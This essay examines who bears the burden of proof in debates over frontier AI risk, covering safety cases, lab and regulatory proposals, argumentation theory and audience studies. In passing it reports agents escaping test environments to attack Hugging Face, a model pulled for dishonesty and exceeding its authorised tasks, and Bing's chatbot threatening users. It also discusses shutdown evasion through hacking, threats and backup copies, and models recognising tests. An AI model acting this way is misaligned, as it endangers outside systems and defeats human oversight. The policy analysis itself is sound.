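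In November 2026 Anthropic nevertheless chose to postpone the first stage of training its next leading model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had prompted the delay. He also said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic has therefore accepted a burden of proof, but it decides when it has met that burden, and it could drop the delay as it dropped the earlier promise.

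### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used safety cases in industries where accidents kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them too. It takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so a developer doesn't have to prove that nothing can go wrong.

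For example, a company might claim that a model will not damage any outside computer during a particular training run. It could support the claim with three further ones:

1. The model is unlikely to attack outside computers, because it rarely did so in tests.
2. If it tries, it can't reach them, because experts spent weeks trying to break out of the same environment and failed.
3. If it does get out, staff will stop it in time, because they did so in every drill.

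Setting the argument out like this helps a critic find its weak points. She might find that a single stolen password would both open the environment and switch off the alarms, so the second and third protections could fail together. This would be harder to notice in a list of passed tests, because the list wouldn't include what each test was meant to show. The case also covers only one run, so the company needs a new argument if it gives the model internet access the following week.

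*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a similar requirement from Anthropic's older policy. The company had to make an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Under such a requirement, a developer can't rely on the fact that nobody has found a problem.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it added that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, which it called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. The proposal would therefore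 allow a run to continue with documentation that falls short of a full safety case.

OpenAI's guidelines still change the default, because a training run normally continues until someone decides to stop it, and under the guidelines the people who want it to continue have to make an argument first. By November, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public.

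Some critics want a higher standard. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI assumes that its training must happen and then tries to minimize incidents. Heelan would allow training only if the company guaranteed no interference with public infrastructure or other businesses. He says that if OpenAI can't train well while giving that guarantee, that is the company's problem.

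No amount of testing could support a general guarantee, so a strict reading of Heelan's demand would stop this kind of training altogether. A narrower version is more practical. OpenAI now says frontier training should have no live internet access, which engineers can check more easily than a model's intentions. Mowshowitz takes a position in between, accepting some expected damage if OpenAI could and did pay for it, but not if the damage could be unlimited.

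### Who judges the case

Under OpenAI's guidelines, according to 卜's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone who did not write the safety case must look for holes in it and write a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the training run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, later undermines the case, the guidelines call for a plan to pause every affected run immediately.

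Giving several people separate vetoes makes the burden of proof heavier. Suppose each of three leaders would wrongly approve 20% of unsafe runs and wrongly block 10% of safe ones. If their mistakes were independent, all three would approve only 0.8% of unsafe runs, but at least one would block about 27% of safe runs. Their mistakes probably overlap, though, since they read the same document and work for the same company. Mowshowitz would like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management.

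OpenAI's guidelines give auditors and the board's safety committee access to the case, which is useful only if they can see the relevant information. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but that employees should not share the architectures of its models, which the company fears might leak. OpenAI ran a trial with METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, and METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share.

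Companies have good reason to keep their designs from competitors. But three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had warned inside the company that new architectures could make AI systems harder to understand or control. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. If their warning is right, an outside reviewer who can't examine the design may be missing an important part of the safety case.

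In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within its authorised tasks. This shows that the company will hold back a model even at some loss to itself. It is weaker evidence that the company accepts the new burden of proof, because the tests had found a problem, and a company that acted only on proven danger might have made the same decision. A harder test would be whether OpenAI holds back a model that has good results but a gap in its safety case.

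### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November both companies proposed rules for the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices developers and societies make, and set out principles for legislation. Within hours OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people.

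| Proposal | What has to happen first | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | The developer demonstrates sufficient safeguards before its models pass each threshold | OpenAI leaves enforcement open |
| Amodei's mandatory tests | Government agencies or licensed third parties test the model | Authorities can block a release that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days pass before a much more capable model helps to build its successors | The developer has to wait |
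| Amodei's pacing rule | Safeguards improve in step with capabilities | Authorities can block training or use |

Amodei's testing and pacing rules may place the burden of proof on different parties. Under the testing rule, as described in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, authorities could block releases that pose unacceptable risks, so a regulator might have to identify such a risk before acting. The pacing rule, as Gupta describes it in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, would bar companies from training or deploying more capable systems unless they meet matching safety standards. If test results were inconclusive, the regulator might be unable to block a release under the first rule, while the developer might be unable to proceed under the second. A law would have to specify who bears the burden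 under each rule.

The waiting period involves no burden of proof, since the developer only has to let the time pass. It gives researchers longer to find problems, but it ends on schedule even if they have learned very little. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version itself, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

OpenAI's proposal goes further than its position in September. The company said then that the international standards it wanted were not meant as a licensing system or compulsory approval of models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). It now wants developers to demonstrate their safeguards at each threshold, starting with the ability to reliably monitor what a model does. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)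 traces the idea to an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published eight days earlier.

Somebody also has to decide when a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports Pachocki's own reservations that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the improvement that comes from letting a model reason step by step. The scores OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Unless that changes, a developer could influence whether it ever has to meet the burden of proof, because it would supply the measurement that triggers it.

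### Prohibition until two conditions are met

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. Anyone who wants to build superintelligence would have to bring about both conditions, because the ban would continue if the evidence remained inconclusive or the public remained divided.

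OpenAI has taken a similar position on a narrower question. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes its view that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, "unless and until it can be done safely". The company says the decision must also depend on informed democratic choices. The Statement also requires both safety and public consent, but it is stricter because it covers superintelligence however people build it, and because a developer's own judgement that it is safe would not be enough.

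A system could meet one of the two conditions and not the other. Scientists might agree that it was safe while most people still didn't want it, perhaps because they feared for their jobs, or the public might want a system that was dangerous. Neither condition sets a numerical threshold, so a government would have to decide what share of scientists makes a broad consensus, and which scientists to ask.

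Critics of such a default can object that the first condition may be impossible to meet. Nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, and results from weaker systems may not carry over. A nominally temporary ban could then last indefinitely. Supporters can answer that scientists might agree on a method of building and controlling such systems before anyone uses it at full scale, and that failure to agree would be a good reason not to build one. The answer is reasonable if the alternative is a serious risk of extinction. It won't persuade someone who puts that risk at one in a thousand and expects superintelligence to cure diseases, because she thinks people will die during each year of delay who could have been saved.

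Other objections concern what happens while a ban is in force. Cowen worries about China, Narayanan and Kapoor have doubts about restrictions, and President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the danger of China catching up. These predictions need support, as does the assumption that countries would obey a ban. A ban that only the most careful developers respected could leave the work to less careful ones, which is also the argument for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

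## Shifting the burden of proof as a debating tactic

Supporters and opponents of a ban on superintelligence both make claims they need to defend, and both can try to avoid defending them. Pragma-dialectics, the theory in which anyone who advances a standpoint must defend it if asked, describes two ways of doing this. A speaker *evades* the burden of proof by acting as if her claim needs no defence, and *shifts* it by demanding that someone who only doubted the claim disprove it.

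### How speakers escape a burden

Suppose Paul says that a new AI model is safe. Nora asks how he knows, and he answers, "Show me that it isn't." Van Eemeren, in *The Opening Stage*, finds three mistakes in replies like this. Paul makes Nora responsible for defending a claim, attributes to her a claim she never made (that the model is dangerous), and treats her doubt as an opposing view. If she accepts the challenge and fails, nobody will have examined Paul's claim that the model is safe.

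Most speakers shift the burden of proof less bluntly. In 1981 a former Dutch minister said he suspected that money from bank robberies had paid for recent protests. He added that he couldn't prove it and that "it's not my responsibility to find out". Van Eemeren argues that it was the minister's responsibility, because he had made the allegation.

A speaker can also shift the burden by asking a question. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's answer when he was asked in 2016 about AI causing human extinction: "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He then suggested that people would turn the computers off. The listener seems to have to explain how people could fail to notice, although Schmidt was the one predicting that they would notice. By 2023 he was calling AI an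 existential risk himself, mainly because of how people might misuse it.

A speaker can evade the burden of proof by calling a claim obvious or by personally guaranteeing it, as a Dutch football coach did when he told an interviewer "I guarantee you" that his club would run short of young players. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, come close to this when they defend rules that would make AI developers register their largest systems. They concede that some companies might have to do unnecessary paperwork, but write that "we can safely say that this risk is practically negligible". The only support in that sentence is a comparison with the dangers of AI. They give a reason later, when they point out that large developers have already promised to take some of the more demanding steps they propose.

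### Claims that no objection can reach

A speaker can also word a claim so that nothing counts against it. Van Eemeren's example is "Man is a hunter by nature." If someone mentions an uncle who has never hunted, the speaker can say the uncle isn't a real man.

Swoboda and colleagues find a similar problem in what they call the argument from human frailty, which they reconstruct from comments by several critics of extinction warnings. One of these critics, Noel Sharkey, blames "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". The argument runs roughly as follows:

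1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, such as carelessness, malice or bad regulation.
2. People can therefore reduce the threat by reducing those failings.
3. They have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying how a superintelligence might take over.

Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work separately and do nothing reckless, but whose results are dangerous in combination. A defender of the argument can reply that failing to coordinate is also a human failing. If the defender keeps answering this way, every harm from technology counts as a human failing, because people built the technology. The first premise is then true whatever happens, but it no longer supports the conclusion, because reducing the relevant failings might require the research that the defender calls unnecessary.

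People who fear superintelligence can protect their claims in the same way. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that anyone could switch off a superintelligence, because it "would anticipate human attempts to shut it down". Whatever safeguard a critic suggests, a defender can reply that a true superintelligence would get round it. But greater ability doesn't guarantee success, since even the best chess player can't win with only a king. Swoboda and colleagues partly avoid the problem by naming methods it might use, such as hacking, threats and backup copies on other networks, which engineers can examine one at a time.

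Swoboda and colleagues are more convincing when they discuss Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer, which was "don't build one". To follow it, people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. They note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some training on their own, which is some evidence that individual companies can stop, but not that all companies can agree to stop.

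### When the other side does owe an answer

Asking an opponent for reasons is often fair. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser explain that once a speaker has made an adequate case for a disputed claim, anyone who still opposes it has to argue against it. Before July 2026, someone who said that OpenAI's test environments might fail to contain its agents had to give reasons. The agents then broke out and attacked Hugging Face, and this new evidence shifted the burden to anyone who still called the environments secure.

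When two people both have views to defend, one of them has to defend theirs first. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser compare two conversations. In the first, a woman says in passing that Jan's train leaves at ten, and her friend thinks it leaves at another time. The friend should explain first, because the woman had no reason to expect an objection. In the second, someone says "You dropped it!" about a broken vase, the other person denies it, and the accuser says, "Make me believe you didn't." The accuser should have gone first, since people don't normally assume that their friends break vases.

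By this reasoning, a researcher who tells the public that AI may kill everyone should present his argument first, because he can expect people to object. Once he has done so, a sceptic who says the danger is tiny can't keep replying that the burden of proof is on the researcher.

Van Eemeren allows a speaker to refuse to defend a claim if she has already defended it against the same person and nothing has changed, or if her opponent won't commit to anything or follow any rules. A safety researcher needn't keep answering the same post, but a new incident or test result could oblige her to return to the question.

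Access to the evidence also matters. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) discusses employers who treat a score from an AI model as evidence of a job applicant's integrity. An employer must support that interpretation, because an applicant may have no way to disprove it. Outsiders are in much the same position when a company challenges them to find a fault in a model they can't examine.

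### Five questions to ask

These points suggest a test for deciding whether someone has shifted the burden unfairly:

1. Which proposition is at issue?
2. Who advanced it?
3. Is the burden on belief or on action?
4. Has anyone stated the standard of proof?
5. Would the speaker accept the same rule with the sides reversed?

Answering "no" to the last question doesn't prove the speaker is being unfair, since the two sides may differ in some relevant way. But she then has to identify the difference and defend it.

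In September 2026 Homeland Security Newswire answered Amodei under a headline ending "Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence". It was fair to ask him for evidence, because the question was whether to believe his own forecast about swarms of AI agents. But the demand was incomplete because it set no definite standard. It would be unfair to use it to reject his call for a slower pace, which may need much less proof than his forecast.

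The Statement on Superintelligence places the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. It would ban development until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", which states at least part of the standard they must meet. Supporters probably wouldn't accept the reverse rule, under which governments could not ban anything until scientists broadly agreed that the ban was safe. They can answer that extinction, unlike a ban, is irreversible. The burden would shift unfairly only if someone inferred from the lack of consensus that superintelligence would kill everyone.

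### Raised standards and retreats

A critic who asks for a real incident, gets one, and then asks for something else may be raising the standard to avoid admitting it has been met. After the attack on Hugging Face, Breakthrough Journal objected that there was little evidence the agents had acted of their own volition. This objection would change the question if it came from someone who had asked only whether agents could escape, but the attack never met the standard of someone who had always asked whether AI has hostile goals of its own.

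When a model passes its safety tests, campaigners sometimes object that it may have recognised that it was being tested. The objection is sound, but campaigners who raise it should be able to describe a result that would reassure them, because otherwise no further testing will meet their standard.

A speaker can also retreat to a weaker claim when challenged and later return to the stronger one. Two headlines from 2026 make this possible. The Financial Express used "AI could kill all humans" for a story about a researcher's estimate of more than 10%. A defender asked for evidence of that figure might fall back on the word "could". Marcus's headline included "AI is not going to kill all humans", but his article told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. Evidence about the next four years might support the article but not the headline, which has no time limit. Defenders of either headline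 would be retreating in this way only if they argued just for the weaker claim and then went on using the stronger one.

### Motives and distractions

Some people answer a claim by discussing its effects or the people who make it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in 2024 that concentrating on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". She also called the threat very unlikely and doubted that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. The complaint about focus isn't enough without those reasons, because a warning can be true even if it distracts people.

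Critics say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms because it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies direct attention to the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it draws attention from present harms. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. Interest in AI ethics stayed steady or grew.

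They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept there may be some trade-offs. Most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024. Extinction has received far more attention since September 2026, so someone would have to check whether the conclusion still holds. Whoever claims that the new attention is displacing work on present harms should provide the figures.

People who want stricter rules also attack motives. Casper and colleagues end their paper with a remark by S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, that a demand for scientific proof is "usually the first reaction of the guilty". Green knew the tobacco industry well, but as a general rule his remark fails the fifth question, because campaigners who demand proof that AI is safe would hardly accept that their demand was a sign of guilt.

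Motives are sometimes relevant. Van Eemeren and Garssen (2023) say in *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* that it is reasonable to attack someone personally for falsely claiming to be an expert or to be trustworthy. An undisclosed financial interest is a good reason to give less weight to a person's word, but it doesn't refute an argument that readers can check. The same applies to advocates. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published both the call for a pause and the Statement on Superintelligence. Their paper lists his affiliation on its first page, and readers can judge its reasoning without trusting him.

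### Does "evidence-based" policy mean waiting?

In September 2024 Newsom had to decide whether to sign SB 1047, a bill intended to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote an open letter urging him not to sign it. Casper and colleagues quote their claim that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind the bill addressed. The members also warned that the bill "could have unintended consequences" for American competitiveness. If a possible harm from AI needs evidence before it counts, the same requirement applies to a possible harm from regulation.

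On 24 September, 17 researchers made a more careful case in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. Newsom vetoed the bill five days later, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

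Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from getting the evidence needed to meet it. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to adopt process regulation.

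| | Bommasani and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What should wait for strong evidence | Highly committal policy | Possibly substantive regulation |
| What should happen now | Research on risks, more transparency, early-warning systems | Laws requiring registration, risk assessments and incident reports |
| Thresholds based on computing power | No solid evidence supports the present numbers | Possibly the only workable measure until agencies can evaluate risks well |

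The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues say that transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks and that a registry of capable models might be useful, but they want more study of which models to include and what developers should disclose. Casper and colleagues would legislate first and learn from the results.

Casper and colleagues have the better argument about registration. If the threshold for registering models is too low, a few companies fill in forms needlessly, whereas a ban with too low a threshold blocks harmless products. The same uncertainty is therefore a much better reason to delay a ban than to delay a register. But some of their 15 proposals would be more burdensome than registration. An independent risk assessment, for example, requires outside experts and access to a company's secrets.

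They are also right that waiting gives companies some control over the evidence. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers routinely warn companies that an engineer's email about a defect may help an opponent in court, which gives developers a reason not to write dangers down. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a similar problem in lawsuits. People who challenge an AI system often need evidence before a court will order the company to hand over its records, but that evidence is in the records.

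When regulators ask for evidence, companies may supply much of it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed US rules for AI, warns of "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. A demand for more evidence can make this worse if only the companies can afford to produce it.

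The tobacco comparison is weaker. Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which of three quotations is about AI. One is from Lofgren's letter, one is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The quotations sound alike, but an honest person with too little evidence would say much the same thing. The doctor's demand was unreasonable because the US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody had made a comparable finding about AI catastrophes when Newsom vetoed the bill.

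Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 researchers did not disclose in the statement their ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta and Databricks. A later note said that several had unlisted affiliations but didn't name them. This criticism is fair, because lawmakers were likely to rely partly on the group's reputation, but it doesn't show that the proposed standard is wrong.

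More seriously, nobody can tell when the standard has been met. Bommasani and colleagues define neither "high" nor "highly committal". The first of their four milestones is a classification of AI risks, but Casper and colleagues point out that a large one already existed when the milestone was written. An opponent of regulation could always say a better classification was needed.

As a remedy, Bommasani and colleagues propose a blueprint that matches possible future conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a condition is could still agree in advance on how to respond if it occurs. Without such an agreement, calls to wait for evidence can continue indefinitely. For example, lawmakers might decide that if two independent laboratories find that a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, its developer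 must restrict access within a week. If opponents then raised the standard after seeing the results, everyone would notice.

Calls for evidence have not always delayed regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani and Singer, 2025) made recommendations that informed the final version of another California bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, the kind of process regulation that Casper and colleagues wanted. A supporter of SB 1047 can still object that California went without those reports for a year, and that the new law produces evidence about catastrophic risks but sets no threshold for how much evidence would justify a stricter law.

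## How audiences decide who bears the burden of proof

Shifting the burden of proof helps a speaker only if the audience accepts the shift. Researchers have tested how people judge such shifts, mostly by giving students short written arguments about everyday subjects. Studies of audiences for arguments about AI have usually measured how dangerous people think AI is, not how they judge attempts to shift the burden of proof.

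### The disadvantage of speaking first

Bailenson and Rips (1997), in *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof*, gave 48 students nine short arguments on subjects such as abortion. In each argument, two speakers took turns making three claims each. Every argument had two versions, with the same claims but a different speaker going first. In the abortion argument, either Ted opened by saying that abortion should be legal, or Ron opened by saying that it shouldn't. The students chose which speaker "has got more to do" to prove that he or she was right.

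The students gave the first speaker the greater burden of proof in 58% of their choices, or about 251 of 432, when chance would have given 216. The result passes the usual statistical tests, but the effect is small.

The quality of the claims can't explain this, because another 23 students, who rated each claim separately and in random order, found the two speakers' claims about equally strong (3.96 and 3.80 on a seven-point scale). The second speaker always had the last word, which might have helped, but in earlier experiments, published as *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof* (1996), Bailenson and Rips had found that the first speaker was at the same disadvantage even when also speaking last. They also found that readers sometimes thought a speaker had less left to prove after ending with a challenge to the other side. If that holds for arguments about AI, a sceptic who makes several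 claims of her own and finishes with "How could you possibly know?" may seem to have less to prove than she does.

Students also found opening claims less convincing inside an argument. They rated the claims 3.09 on average when they read them alone, 2.67 when an opponent replied, and 2.50 when the same speaker went on to support them. The last result is odd, because support should make a claim more convincing. Bailenson and Rips suggest that the later discussion leads readers to question the opening claim. Readers may also have rated a bare assertion lower because the reasons that followed it were better.

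Bailenson's *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof in Interactive Arguments* (1997) reports the same 58%, number of students and test statistic as the joint paper, so it almost certainly describes the same experiment and isn't a replication. But Bailenson found that speakers whose middle and final claims were stronger had reliably less left to prove, while the joint paper reports that the corresponding correlations for two-sided arguments were not statistically significant. The effect of speaking first is better supported because it also appeared in the 1996 experiments, though the same two researchers ran those.

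Readers can reasonably expect whoever raises a subject to explain first, but explaining first is different from having more to prove. Readers who confuse the two will demand more proof from a researcher who warns the public about AI than from the sceptic who answers him, and more from a company that announces its new model is safe than from the critic who replies.

### What people think of "prove me wrong"

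Van Eemeren and his colleagues Bart Garssen and Bert Meuffels tested how reasonable people find the ways of shifting and evading a burden of proof that pragma-dialectics calls fallacies. Participants rated the last remark in a short dialogue from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In a typical dialogue, A says that B's friend is a bit sneaky, B asks why, and A tells B to explain why the friend isn't sneaky.

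| Last remark | Judges | Mean rating | Mean for acceptable remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the doubter to prove the opposite | 39 students | 2.37 | 4.51 |
| Calls the claim self-evident | 32 students | 3.04 | 4.68 |
| Guarantees or promises that the claim is true | 154 people | 3.29 | 5.18 |
| Asks the listener to trust the speaker | The same 154 | 2.77 | 5.14 |
| Rewords the claim so that no example can refute it | 38 high-school students | 2.93 | 4.76 |

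Telling the doubter to prove the opposite scored about as badly as a direct personal insult. Its worst score was 2.01, in political debates, but the differences between political, scientific and domestic settings weren't statistically reliable in that experiment.

The last row deserves the least confidence. The claims in that experiment were stereotypes, such as the claim that the French are hedonists "by nature". Some of the high-school students worked out what the researchers were testing, and two rewrote the stereotypes. Van Eemeren and his colleagues call it the most dubious experiment in their series.

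The other results held up when the team repeated them. Another 47 students rejected claims that a speaker merely called obvious, and another 83 people rejected guarantees and appeals to trust. "Prove that it isn't" was also among the other items in three later experiments, where its average ratings were 2.49, 2.74 and 2.91. *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated* (2014) reports that the project lasted 13 years and covered 24 fallacies, and that ordinary arguers consistently rated fallacious moves as unreasonable and sound ones as reasonable.

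People were much worse at stating the rule. About three quarters of those who explained their ratings of "prove that it isn't" could say something like "whoever alleges, has to prove". Barely a third could do so when the speaker called a claim obvious, and nobody could when the speaker guaranteed it. Most people still saw what was wrong in the particular case. When a manager promised that the economy would recover within a year, they pointed out that he had no control over it.

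They accepted a florist's guarantee that flowers would stay fresher in his van, because he gave it as a reason and knew about flowers. By the same standard, an audience might accept an AI company's promise to switch off a faulty model, because the company can do that, but reject its promise that no model will ever become dangerous.

In the first two experiments in the table, the fallacy was easy to spot because one person made a claim and the other only asked for reasons. Public arguments about AI are rarely that simple. *I Don’t Have Anything To Prove Here* uses dialogues that are closer to them, because both speakers hold a view. Seventy Dutch high-school students aged 17 and 18 read dialogues in which one speaker refused to defend their own view and told the other to go first. The researchers tried to hide who had started each discussion, since readers might expect that person to give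 reasons first.

Some refusals came from people with a presumption in their favour. For example, Eric wants to raise the speed limit to 150 kilometres an hour, and Peter, who wants to keep it at 120, says that Eric should do the explaining. The students judged such refusals unreasonable, but less so than refusals where neither side had a presumption. When the refusal was a response to an accusation, as when a man tells his partner to prove her claim that he cheated, they found it as reasonable as an ordinary, acceptable reply. Giving a reason for refusing, such as that the other person was proposing something new, made no significant difference.

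If people judge arguments about AI in the same way, their verdict will depend on what they see as the status quo. Listeners who think of AI development as normal may demand less proof from a company executive who says "we're simply carrying on, so you explain why we should stop," while those who think of each new model as a new plan may demand less from the executive's critics.

*Burden Of Proof* (1998) describes French television debates on subjects such as astrology, UFOs and alternative medicine, in which what passed for normal determined which side had to prove its case. The exchanges were hostile, and the study suggests that people in a friendlier discussion would take on a burden of proof more willingly. It examines what the debaters did and doesn't measure whether viewers agreed with them.

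### When "nobody has found any harm" persuades people

In a 2004 study of arguments from ignorance, Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn gave people short conversations about whether a drug had side effects. People found the argument that no experiment had found any more convincing after many experiments than after one, and more convincing when the listener in the conversation already leaned toward believing the drug had none. Evidence that the drug had side effects was generally more convincing than a similar amount of evidence that it didn't. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir continue this work in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* and point out that scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative results.

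An example with made-up numbers shows why all three patterns are sensible. Suppose a test detects 70% of harmful drugs and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. A positive result multiplies the odds that a drug is harmful by 7 (0.7 divided by 0.1). A negative result multiplies the odds that it is harmless by only 3 (0.9 divided by 0.3), so one positive result is stronger evidence than one negative result. Two independent negative results multiply the odds that the drug is harmless by 9. Someone who starts out thinking the drug is 80% likely to be harmless reaches about 92% after one negative result, while someone who starts at 20% reaches only about 43%.

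Two people can therefore disagree about whether a new AI model's safety test results are reassuring without either reasoning badly. But the drug conversations don't show that people notice when a search was poor. An audience is right to give more weight to fifty independent tests than to one, but not if the model recognised all fifty as tests.

### Arguments that help the other side

Craig McKenzie, Susanna Lee and Karen Chen reported in 2002 that people who had read a strong case for one side of a legal dispute could become more confident in that side after reading a weak case for the other. This happened even though the weak case contained some evidence against what they believed. McKenzie and his colleagues explained that people expect a case to have a certain minimum strength and count it against a speaker who falls short.

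A listener can reasonably become less confident that AI is safe after hearing a weak argument for its safety. Suppose the listener thinks a well-informed optimist has an 80% chance of being able to give a strong argument if AI is safe, and a 40% chance if it is dangerous. If the optimist gives a weak argument, the listener should multiply the odds that AI is safe by a third (0.2 divided by 0.6).

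Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, modeled mathematically how listeners allow for a speaker's wish to persuade them. In the model, weak evidence for a claim lowers listeners' belief in it only if they expect the speaker to choose the strongest evidence available. The researchers tested the model with a game in which contestants show sticks to a judge to convince him that the sticks in a hidden set are long or short on average. The model fitted people's answers better than rival models did.

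These results give some support to Whately's advice that a debater who has the presumption should not argue unnecessarily. If a sceptic who only doubts a forecast of catastrophe gives a weak argument that catastrophe is impossible, listeners may assume she has no better one and become more worried than if she had said nothing. Similarly, if a campaigner's only example of a dangerous AI turns out to be trivial, listeners may assume he has no better one and become less worried. Listeners can also be wrong to assume this, because a television guest with thirty seconds left may have much better arguments than the one he gives.

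### The Munk Debate

In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in Toronto on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against. Audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, while opposition rose from 33% to 36%. The side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though most of the audience still supported the motion.

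The motion gave no date or probability, so how much each side had to prove depended on the meaning of "threat". If a threat is any risk large enough to worry about, Bengio and Tegmark only had to defend a modest probability, and their opponents had to argue that the probability was close to zero. Bengio and Tegmark had much more to prove if the word means something that will probably happen.

LeCun suggested that there was no existential threat because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would solve it. These positions are closer than they sound, since people can agree that work will prevent a disaster and still disagree about whether the disaster is a threat. Mitchell rejected any such threat in the foreseeable future and argued that talking about one distracted people from present harms. She and LeCun were both making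 predictions, so they also bore a burden of proof. The speakers also repeatedly turned to how soon advanced AI would arrive and what governments should do, neither of which was in the motion.

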